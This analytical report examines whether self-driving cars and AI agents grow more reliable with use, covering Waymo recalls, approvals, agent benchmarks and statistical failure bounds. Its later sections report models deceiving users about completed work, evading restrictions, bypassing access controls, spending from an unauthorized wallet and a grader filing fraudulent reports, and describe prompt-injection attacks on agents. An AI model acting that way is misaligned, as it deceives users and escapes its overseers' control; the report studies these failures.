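Another recall, filed at the same time, concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signals and then had its view of the officer blocked, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already updated its cars.

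### Who approved each step

In California, Waymo needs approval from two agencies to carry paying passengers in a new area. The DMV decides whether and where the cars may drive. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then reviews the company's plan for keeping passengers safe. Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, gives the dates:

| Area | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
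|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | March 2025 | May 2025 |
| More of northern and southern California, and a new vehicle | November 2025 | August 2026 |

The process is public, but in Huneycutt's description, neither agency's rules set a failure rate that Waymo had to meet. The DMV has to be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". The CPUC leaves road safety to the DMV, and its staff checked only whether the passenger plan met the rules. San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, but the staff ruled the objection out of scope. By contrast, airlines seeking permission for longer flights know the exact engine shutdown rate that the FAA will accept.

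Waymo also has its own gates. It says it uses the methods in its safety case to judge whether the software is ready, and internal committees decided on the school-bus fix and recall. Outsiders can see the results of those decisions more easily than the thresholds behind them.

In April 2026, California added a minimum mileage to its rules. Companies must now complete 50,000 test miles in each phase for ordinary vehicles and provide a safety case, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). The mileage is a weak test by itself. At the rate in Waymo's human benchmark, a driver would average 0.19 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A car ten times as dangerous would average 1.9, but would still have about a 15% chance of finishing without an injury crash. Approval therefore has to depend mainly on the safety case.

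The DMV's freeway ban was a stronger use of evidence because the DMV responded to a precursor without waiting for a death. The FAA does the same when it monitors engine shutdowns.

### Cruise and Tesla

Waymo and Cruise, which was then owned mostly by General Motors, received permission on the same day in August 2023 to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, citing the danger and misrepresentation of safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

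Disengagement counts would probably miss a failure like the dragging, because it came from what the car did after a rare kind of crash, with no safety driver to intervene. The dispute over information also mattered, because a regulator that relies on a company's own reports can't safely extend the company's permissions if it no longer trusts those reports.

Tesla's robotaxi service still used human drivers when Waymo opened its freeway rides in November 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. Those drivers may have prevented some crashes, so Tesla's record up to then is not comparable with Waymo's driverless miles.

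### RAND's case for early deployment

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued for releasing self-driving cars early in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They compared releasing cars that were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term. In some, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

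The argument for early release is partly that a car safer than the person it replaces reduces expected deaths with every mile it drives, even if it never improves. The argument also relies on reliability growth, because early release gives cars experience on the road that makes later cars safer.

Using this arithmetic requires knowing that the cars are safer, and a 10% advantage is very hard to detect. Measuring a crash rate to within 10% takes about 380 crashes. At the human rates above, that means about 100 million miles for injury crashes and 35 billion for deaths. A company could easily release cars that it believed were 10% safer but were actually 10% more dangerous.

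Waymo's record supports the general claim that waiting does harm, but it doesn't test the case of a 10% advantage, because Waymo's measured advantage was already far larger than that after 56 million miles. If the benchmark is right, keeping its cars off the road until they were perfect would have meant about 840 more injury crashes. The number of lives saved so far must be small, since human drivers would be expected to kill only about three people over the same distance. RAND's largest figures depend on self-driving cars replacing a large share of all driving, and Waymo's total to date is less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year.

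The evidence that use makes the cars safer is mixed. Driving on public roads revealed the school-bus and freeway faults, and Waymo could send a fix to every car within two weeks of starting. But an update created the school-bus fault, the first fixes did not stop either kind of incident, and the reduction in injury crashes has stayed at 82%. Waymo's advantage seems to have come largely from work done before its fleet grew large, which could include supervised driving and simulation as well as its early driverless miles.

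RAND's argument also depends on regulators and the public tolerating early failures. If they don't, releasing a car too soon can delay the benefits it was meant to bring forward. Cruise was suspended less than 11 weeks after it got permission to serve all of San Francisco, and it never resumed driverless service there. Waymo now reportedly plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. If it again took 56 days to fix a fault, a fleet of that size would drive more than four times as far in that time as today's fleet would, assuming the distance per car stayed the same.

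## Are AI agents becoming more reliable as their use expands?

Waymo's weekly rides took almost two years to grow 25-fold, but software agents can spread much faster. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on October 21, 2026, that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. If each of them gave Muse one task a day, a failure that occurs once in a million tasks would happen about ten times a day.

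### How companies have released agents

Anthropic started on a much smaller scale with an agent that operates a web browser. In August 2025 it offered the agent to 1,000 subscribers and published the results of tests in which web pages, emails and documents contained hidden hostile instructions. These attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added new safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. Anthropic wanted to bring this rate much closer to zero before a wider release, but it didn't name a target.

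An agent's failure rate depends on how often users' agents encounter attacks as well as on the attack success rate. If one task in 1,000 involved an attack, a success rate of 11.2% would mean about one hijacked task in 9,000.

OpenAI has released its Dots in steps. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents. A Dot can, for example, watch a user's internet bill and look for a better deal if the price rises. At the launch on September 29, 2026, a Dot on a personal account required a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). OpenAI tested Dots with selected subscribers to the $20 Plus plan in November and opened them to all Plus subscribers on December 2. Dots are on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more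 people in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's stated reasons for these steps, which look like a staged deployment, did not include a failure rate. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, gave two reasons for starting with Pro subscribers: Dots need a lot of computing power, and a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI said more efficient models had made the December expansion possible. Competition may also have been a factor, since *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the expansion as a move against Meta.

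The December step also gave Dots more permissions. They can now sign in to websites with a user's stored passwords. They can also make purchases for Plus subscribers in the United States, though the user still has to approve each one. If Dots start failing more often, OpenAI will have to work out whether the new users or the new permissions are responsible.

Reliability did affect which model Dots use. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Dots launched on the older GPT-6 Astra instead. Such deception would also have made failure data from users less reliable, since a user who believes that a task succeeded won't report a failure.

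### Fifteen models over two years

Companies publish little about how often their agents fail for customers, so most of the evidence about trends comes from tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

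They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent plays an airline's customer service assistant and can issue refunds or change bookings. The agents attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random. They combined the results into 12 measures, grouped into four dimensions:

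| Dimension | What it covers | Result in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, use similar actions and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with broken tools, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope well with broken tools and changed formats, but many are still sensitive to wording |
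| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | Confidence matches success better, but separates successes from failures better only on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results | Markedly fewer violations, and serious ones are rare |

The overall score, the average of the first three dimensions, improved only slightly across models released over 24 months, with a moderate rise on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from the average because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and fails catastrophically 1% of the time could still score well. Engineers count failures in each severity class separately for the same reason.

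If a failure is an incomplete task, agents fail less often than they did two years ago, because their accuracy improved substantially over that period. The score can still stay flat because its measures are meant to be independent of accuracy.

The measure of consistent outcomes shows how the two can diverge. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

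(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent whose success rate rises from 20% to 50% on every task fails much less often, but its consistency score drops from 0.36 to 0. If its success rate then rises to 80%, the score only returns to 0.36.

Consistency still matters for deployment, because users can avoid failures only if they can tell which tasks cause them. An agent that always fails at refunds and always succeeds at bookings is easy to use safely, but one that fails at random on both is not, even if its average success rate is the same.

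An older result suggests that real agents are somewhere in between. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks and on all eight attempts at a task 25% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been only 2%. So its failures were concentrated in certain tasks but far from fully predictable.

Errors in a test can also distort these comparisons. An earlier study had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the answer key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was significantly higher on those than on the full set, and nearly every agent also scored better on predictability and safety. A developer who corrected the answer key between two versions of an agent could easily mistake the higher scores for an improvement in the agent.

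The tests are too small to show much about severe failures. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 runs. By the rule of three, an agent with no serious violations in 130 independent runs could still commit one in every 43 runs, and repeated attempts at the same task provide less evidence because they are not independent. Rabanser and colleagues also ran each benchmark with a single set of supporting software, and note that other software could give quite different results. They plan to test products such as Claude Code and Codex.

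### Longer tasks

Companies are giving agents longer tasks as well as more users. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how success rates change with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, attempted each task three times with each of two sets of supporting software, completing 23,392 runs in total. The table gives single-attempt success rates with the simpler software, for all ten models and for the best three.

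| Time a person would need | Average of ten models | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 96.0% | 93.9% |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 84.8% | 78.8% | 81.8% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 82.8% |

The average failure rate doubled from about 24% on the shortest tasks to 48% on the longest. For the best three models, it roughly tripled, from 6–7% to 17–20%. The study left out the leading commercial models, so current agents may do considerably better at every length. But failures per task will probably still increase when users move to longer tasks, even if the agent stays the same.

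Whether this counts as lower reliability depends on whether failures are counted per task or per hour of human work. DeepSeek V3 failed about one in 14 of the shortest tasks, which is at most 70 minutes of human work per failure. It failed about one in five of the longest tasks, which is nearly ten hours or more of human work per failure. It was therefore less reliable per task on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but much more reliable per hour of work.

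Khanal and colleagues describe the decline as faster than a constant chance of error at each step would produce. That conclusion depends on their assumption that tasks of 30 to 120 minutes involve about four times as many steps as the shortest tasks. Measured by how long the tasks take people, the decline is much slower than a constant error rate would produce. At a constant rate per minute, a model with a 93% chance of completing five minutes of work would have only about a 17% chance of completing two hours, but DeepSeek V3's success rate was 80%.

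How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps it takes an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length may need 15 to 25. This probably helps explain why scores fell more with task length for software than for documents. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished tasks, the average score for software tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest. For document tasks, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

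METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, combines length and reliability in one figure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. According to Khanal and colleagues, METR found that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. The 80% horizon is much shorter, and it doesn't always rise in step. These are METR's estimates from late 2025 for two models that have since been superseded:

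| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was almost 80% longer, but its 80% horizon was slightly shorter. If failures arrived at a constant rate per minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The actual 80% horizon was far shorter, so the model must have failed at many short tasks while completing some very long ones. Someone deciding whether to let an agent work unattended needs to know about the failures on short tasks, and the 50% horizon gives little information about them.

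### Errors within a task

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) examined how agents' success rates change as a task gets longer, using 10,664 runs by nine models on artificial tasks that a program can check exactly. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had 16.

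If an agent has the same chance r of getting each step right, its chance of completing H steps is r^H. To complete 16 steps 90% of the time, it must get each step right 99.3% of the time. Mittal found that this formula is too optimistic for long tasks, because errors became more common as a run went on. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it.

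These results suggest that an agent can become less reliable during a single run as its earlier mistakes affect later steps. One long task may therefore be riskier than several short ones with the same total number of steps, if someone checks the work between tasks.

The models were mostly small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so their success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. Each chain result also appears to come from only about 15 runs, since every figure is a multiple of one-fifteenth. The estimate of deterioration within a run is more informative because it pools many long runs, although newer models may recover from mistakes better.

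Both studies also tried changes that might help with long tasks. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad for recording important facts, but it didn't improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks. Mittal shortened the history that the agent had to read at each step, which developers often do to save money, and success then fell faster as tasks got longer. Developers therefore need to test such changes before relying on them.

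### Why a failure rate might fall

An agent's failure rate can fall because its developer switches to a better model, because engineers fix faults that appeared in use, or because users learn which tasks to delegate. Reliability engineers count only the second as reliability growth.

A new model can improve an agent even if nobody has learned from the old model's failures. In OpenAI's replay, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same coding tasks, so a change in what users asked for can't explain why Astra received fewer severe flags. But an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from a generally better model and how much from training on past failures. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for the improvements in calibration and safety, but they can't confirm this either, because the training methods are secret.

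A reliability forecast depends on whether agents improve mostly through fixes made during use or through new models. In a reliability growth model, more use leads to more fixes and a lower failure rate. If most of the improvement comes from new models, its timing depends on when they are released, and running more tasks on the current model won't speed it up.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clearer case of fixing faults found in use. OpenAI gave some staff access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model was more persistent than earlier ones and often looked for ways around restrictions instead of stopping. OpenAI's prior tests had not caught this. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that examines the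 whole course of a task and can pause it. It then restored limited access.

This is "test, analyze, and fix" applied to an agent, and the small first stage revealed failures for OpenAI to fix. OpenAI says that better results on the tests based on real failures led to safer behaviour in use. When it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was low-severity. Several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

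However, OpenAI published no failure rates from before or after the pause. The replays covered a small set of known failures, so they show how well the safeguards handle those failures, not how often new kinds will appear. "Several weeks" without a serious failure doesn't give an upper limit on the failure rate unless the number of tasks is also known. Some of the benefit comes from the monitor, which can stop a harmful action without making the model less likely to attempt it.

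An agent's failure rate can change with the tasks users choose to give it, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent fails on 24% of its shortest tasks and 48% of its longest, as the average model did in Khanal and colleagues' tests. If users divide their tasks evenly between the two, it fails 36% of the time. If they learn to give it short tasks four times out of five, the rate drops to 29%.

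Users who come to trust an agent may give it harder and longer tasks. Its failure rate could then stay level or rise even while engineers fix faults, as may have happened with Waymo's injury rate.

### A missing growth curve

No company appears to have published a reliability growth curve for a deployed agent. Drawing one would require knowing how much the agent had been used when each failure happened and when each fix was made.

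OpenAI's replay comes closest, because it counts failures by severity over a known number of tasks for two models. But two models give only two points, and almost any curve can pass through two points. The tasks were simulated from the work of OpenAI's own staff, and the comparison doesn't include how much use or how many fixes came between the models. Without that information, nobody can estimate the growth exponent β or test whether the failures follow a power curve.

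Rabanser and colleagues compare the field today to the early days of software reliability, when engineers counted defects and estimated failure rates but had no systematic growth models. They argue that researchers should measure how agents behave now while developing the formal models. For now, developers who want to use a growth model have to borrow its parameters from aircraft equipment or ordinary software, or estimate them from their own private records.

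### Case reports

When companies publish information about failures in practice, they mostly describe individual cases. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a policy for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. The cases included attempts to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission, and all six happened during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI said at the time that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

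Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that 19 cases had been published by October 16. In one, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI has since strengthened its security controls and cut off live internet access during training and evaluation.

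Like the public reports of agents damaging files, these cases don't show how often agents misbehave. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if the 19 cases came from a million runs, and one in 53 million if they came from a billion. OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of runs behind its cases, nor does Anthropic for the ones it disclosed in October, which include the false police tip. Both companies have given rates for controlled tests, such as OpenAI's replay and Anthropic's attacks on its browser agent, but apparently not for live systems.

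The dates of the cases could also give a false impression of improvement, because OpenAI often took months to notice misbehaviour. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and the latest was on October 6. OpenAI didn't discover the June 26 payment from the wallet until September. With delays that long, many failures from August and September could still have been undiscovered in mid-October. The restrictions on internet access may well have reduced the actual number of failures too, but the case reports aren't enough to separate the two effects.

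The count will also depend on how much monitoring OpenAI does. It has extended monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluation runs, so it may find more cases even if its models misbehave less often.

Much of this detection relies on other AI models, which also make mistakes. In the hospital data case, the automated grader didn't consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. In the October 6 case, the grader misbehaved by trying to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. Interpreting a failure rate based on automated grading therefore requires an estimate of how many failures the grader misses. If it catches only half of them, the true rate is twice the measured one. If the grader later improves, the measured rate could rise even though the agent is no less reliable.

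## Which assumptions of the growth models fail for AI agents?

A growth model can turn a list of failures into a forecast only if engineers keep fixing one design, users keep giving it the same kind of work, failures arrive independently, and someone records each one. These conditions hold reasonably well for a radar set on a test bench. All four fail to some degree for AI agents, but most of the resulting problems can be at least partly fixed.

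### Evidence from an older version

The growth models assume that a system changes only through fixes to one design, but companies change their agents far more freely. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent within six weeks in 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, changed how much earlier reasoning the agent kept after a pause, and told it to write less. Anthropic made the third change on the day it released a new model, Opus 4.7. By May, the tasks users had run in February were evidence about a system most of them had stopped using.

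The strictest response to a change in a system or its conditions of use is to discard the old record. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this wasteful because small changes rarely make a system much worse. They calculate how much of the old record an assessor can still use if the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

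The assessor states two beliefs. θ is the confidence that each version meets an engineering goal, a failure rate of ε or lower. φ is the confidence that the new version fails no more often than the old one. Suppose the old version has completed n_A tasks without a failure and the new one n_B. If φ is higher than θ, the confidence that the new version's failure rate is below p is at least

G / (G + H + J)

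G = (φ+θ−1)e^(−ε(n_A+n_B))

H = (1−φ)e^(−pn_B)

J = (φ−θ)e^(−p(n_A+n_B))

In G, both versions meet the goal. In H, the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the required rate. In J, both just miss it. A long clean record for the old version makes J very unlikely but does not make H less likely.

This table shows the formula's results for an agent with a goal of one failure in 100 million tasks and a required rate of one in a million. The assessor is 90% sure that each version meets the goal and 95% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, and wants 95% confidence that the new version meets the required rate. Without the old version's record, the new version would need to complete about 755,000 tasks with no failures.

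| Clean tasks by the old version | Clean tasks the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 755,000 | 510,000 |
| 4.6 million | 170,000 |
| 10 million | 210,000 |
| 100 million | 1.1 million |

The old version's record cuts the requirement by more than three-quarters at best, and beyond 4.6 million tasks it starts to do harm. The assessor has left a 5% chance that the new version is worse. As the old version's record grows, it becomes more believable that the old version is almost perfect, and case H becomes more probable. The assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out this worst case, though Salako and colleagues expect readers to find it absurd. Ruling it out requires evidence for a further belief, such as that excellent versions do not tend to have poor successors.

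*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to about 89.9%. More winter driving can't raise it further, because the limit depends on the assessor's beliefs and the two failure rates. The 1,000 winter scenarios therefore replace only about 120 summer ones. The framework covers a changed environment and leaves software updates to future work.

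How much the old version's record counts towards the new version therefore depends on φ. Salako and colleagues would base φ on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. Under the rule Littlewood and Strigini proposed for judging a method by its track record, a φ of 95% requires 18 earlier updates, none of which made the agent worse. If φ is lower than θ, the old record doesn't count at all under the 2021 formulas for that case, and the new version has to build its own record from scratch.

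### Updates that break what worked

Growth models usually assume that a fix does not add new faults. Retraining fits this assumption poorly because it can change a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the fault.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive open-weight models. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, each new model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that its predecessor had solved. On MBPP, another such set, each new model failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that its predecessor had solved.

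Each model attempted each problem once, so some of these reversals may come from problems where a slight change could flip the result. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reduced this uncertainty by asking 2,000 questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall. It did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, and it did worse in physics but better in law, economics and psychology. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but did worse on 12.7% of questions, and its score in law fell.

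Chance could explain the number of questions on which Qwen got worse. For Llama, Cacioli also gives a higher count, equal to 13.5% of the questions. That count exceeded what chance would produce, but Cacioli did not compare the lower one with chance.

Both studies used small models, but leading models can cause the same problem inside an agent. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports that two coding agents did worse on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, after switching from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. One agent's success rate fell from 78.0% to 71.2% and the other's from 76.8% to 75.6%. The smaller drop could be chance, but the larger one probably occurred because developers had fitted instructions and code to the older model. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over two years of new models, which is another reason to doubt that a new model makes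 an agent more reliable. A φ of 95% looks hard to defend for a change of model, though it may be reasonable for a small fix.

Testing before release catches only some regressions. Anthropic tested the instruction to write less for several weeks and saw no decline. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. The change to the agent's memory contained a bug that kept discarding its reasoning for the rest of a session. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took 15 days to fix it. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints suggested a general decline and were hard to tell from ordinary variation in feedback.

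The best available remedy is to rerun a fixed set of past failures and successes several times on every new version, and to report the results separately for each kind of task. Cacioli found that a single run missed 42% of the questions on which Llama had reliably changed, while three runs per question gave fairly dependable scores. Sheng and Lu tried to predict which correct answers an update would turn wrong, so that a developer could send the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. No single warning sign worked for every task and update, and sending requests to the old model often lost about as many correct answers as it saved.

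### New tasks and wider permissions

The mix of tasks changes even if the agent stays the same. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Anthropic thinks experienced users also gave it more ambitious tasks. A record from the first months of use would therefore contain a larger share of easy, supervised tasks than later use.

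Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, provide a limit that allows for this. They divide the work into classes. If class i makes up a share p_i of actual use and has passed n_i tests without a failure, then with 95% confidence the overall failure rate is at most

3 × the largest value of p_i/n_i

The formula assumes that any failures the tests could have missed are all in the class with the fewest tests relative to its use, and that class must have at least three tests. The 3 comes from the rule of three, and the formula reduces to that rule when the mix of tests matches actual use. Otherwise, it multiplies the rule's limit by the largest ratio of a class's share of use to its share of the tests.

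In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at one in 1,000. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, belong to the rarest class of use. If that class grows to 10.2% of use, the limit rises 51-fold, to about 5%. For an agent, the rarest class might be payments, which become common after the developer lets more users make them.

Running 300 more tests in the rare class keeps the limit at about 0.1% after the same shift, but the limit can still rise to about 0.23% if a different class gains the ten percentage points. Running 300 more tests in each of the five classes keeps the limit at 0.1% whichever class grows, as long as none gains more than ten percentage points.

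The same reasoning applies to a class of tasks that nobody has tested. In the worst case the agent fails every task in the class, so the limit can't be lower than the class's share of use. If 2% of tasks start using a new permission, the limit is at least 2%, however many other tasks the agent has completed.

To use the formula, a developer needs to know what its users are doing. This is feasible, since Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people with a method designed to protect their privacy. Choosing the classes is harder, because the formula assumes that the tests within a class resemble the real tasks in it, but rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to fail.

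The limit also counts only failures, so it stays the same when a wider permission makes each one more harmful.

### One model in every copy

In a Poisson process, one failure doesn't change the probability of another. But copies of an agent share a model, so a redesigned website that confuses one copy will probably confuse many others on the same day. Failures then come in bursts, and their counts vary more than they would in a Poisson process.

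The variance in Waymo's disengagements was about twice what the Poisson model predicts. In the same data, Pan and colleagues found a ratio of observed to predicted variance of 2.99 for Pony AI and about 1.1 for Cruise and Zoox. The usual correction is to multiply the standard errors by the square root of this ratio. At a ratio of 3, 30 failures provide about as much information as 10 independent ones.

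Bursts also make a failure-free record weaker evidence of reliability. By the rule of three, a million tasks without a failure put an upper limit of three per million on the failure rate. If failures always come in bursts of 50, the same record only limits bursts to three per million tasks, and the agent could still average 150 failures per million. A cautious developer can multiply the limit by the size of a burst, but has to guess that size before seeing a burst.

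Agents that run on the same model are also poor at checking one another. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 trials in which one agent handed its work to another. When both were copies of Mistral Small 24B, the first failed on 39.4% of trials and the second on 37.2%. A developer who assumed these failures were independent would have expected both copies to fail on 14.6% of trials. Both failed on 36.3%, so when the first copy failed, the second also failed about 92% of the time.

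Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced this overlap, but also choosing one from a different company made no further difference. Different models still fail together, partly because some tasks are hard for all of them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested language models in a cooperative card game, where differences in difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if the models erred independently. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems.

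Bhardwaj and colleagues do not assume that agents succeed or fail independently. They measure how often the agents succeed together and calculate the lowest overall reliability consistent with those measurements. For a chain of four agents, this method guaranteed a success rate of only 25%. Using more of the data on joint successes raised the guarantee to 41%. This lower bound is safe to rely on, but it may be too low to justify a wider release.

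### Attackers who search for failures

Growth models assume that each task has some chance of triggering a fault, and that this chance stays the same until engineers fix the fault. The assumption fails when an attacker looks for the fault and then triggers it on purpose.

Suppose a certain wording makes an agent reveal passwords, and it turns up by accident in one task in a billion. A fleet running a million tasks a day would reveal a password about once in three years. If an attacker finds the wording and plants it on web pages that the fleet visits in one of every 10,000 tasks, the fleet will reveal about 100 passwords a day. The failure rate has risen 100,000-fold, although the agent hasn't changed. In Bishop and Povyakalo's terms, the attacker has changed the operational profile, and the developer can't limit the size of that change.

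A pilot with no incidents is weak evidence that an agent can withstand attacks, because perhaps nobody has attacked it yet. An agent with a thousand users is a much less attractive target than one with ten million. Pan and colleagues add that hidden instructions and poisoned sources can keep influencing an agent after the original content is gone, so one attack can affect many later tasks.

Attempted attacks are a better measure of exposure than ordinary tasks, and Anthropic's 2025 tests of its browser agent used them. But the success rate per attempt can make the protection look better than it is, because attackers can try again. At the 11.2% rate measured with the new safeguards, an attacker with ten independent tries would succeed at least once 70% of the time.

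A developer could track successful attacks per hour of expert testing, but a falling rate would reflect only the methods those testers know, and a new kind of attack can immediately make it irrelevant. Removing a permission is more dependable, because an agent without access to passwords can't reveal them.

### Failures that nobody records

If people notice fewer of an agent's failures over time, its record will improve even though the agent has not. Suppose an agent always fails ten times per million tasks, but the share of failures that people detect halves with each tenfold increase in use:

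| Tasks completed | True failures per million | Share detected | Recorded failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| 10 million | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| 100 million | 10 | 20% | 2 |

The recorded rates lie exactly on a power curve with a growth exponent β of about 0.7, or a growth rate α of 0.3. That is close to the average of 0.34 for defence programmes, so the curve would not look suspicious. The agent could even get worse unnoticed, because if its true rate rose by half between the first row and the second, the recorded rate would still fall from 8 to 6.

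The rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users is one sign that people check agents less as they get used to them. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers design agents in ways that make oversight difficult, and that long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight requires. The paper draws partly on research into older kinds of automation.

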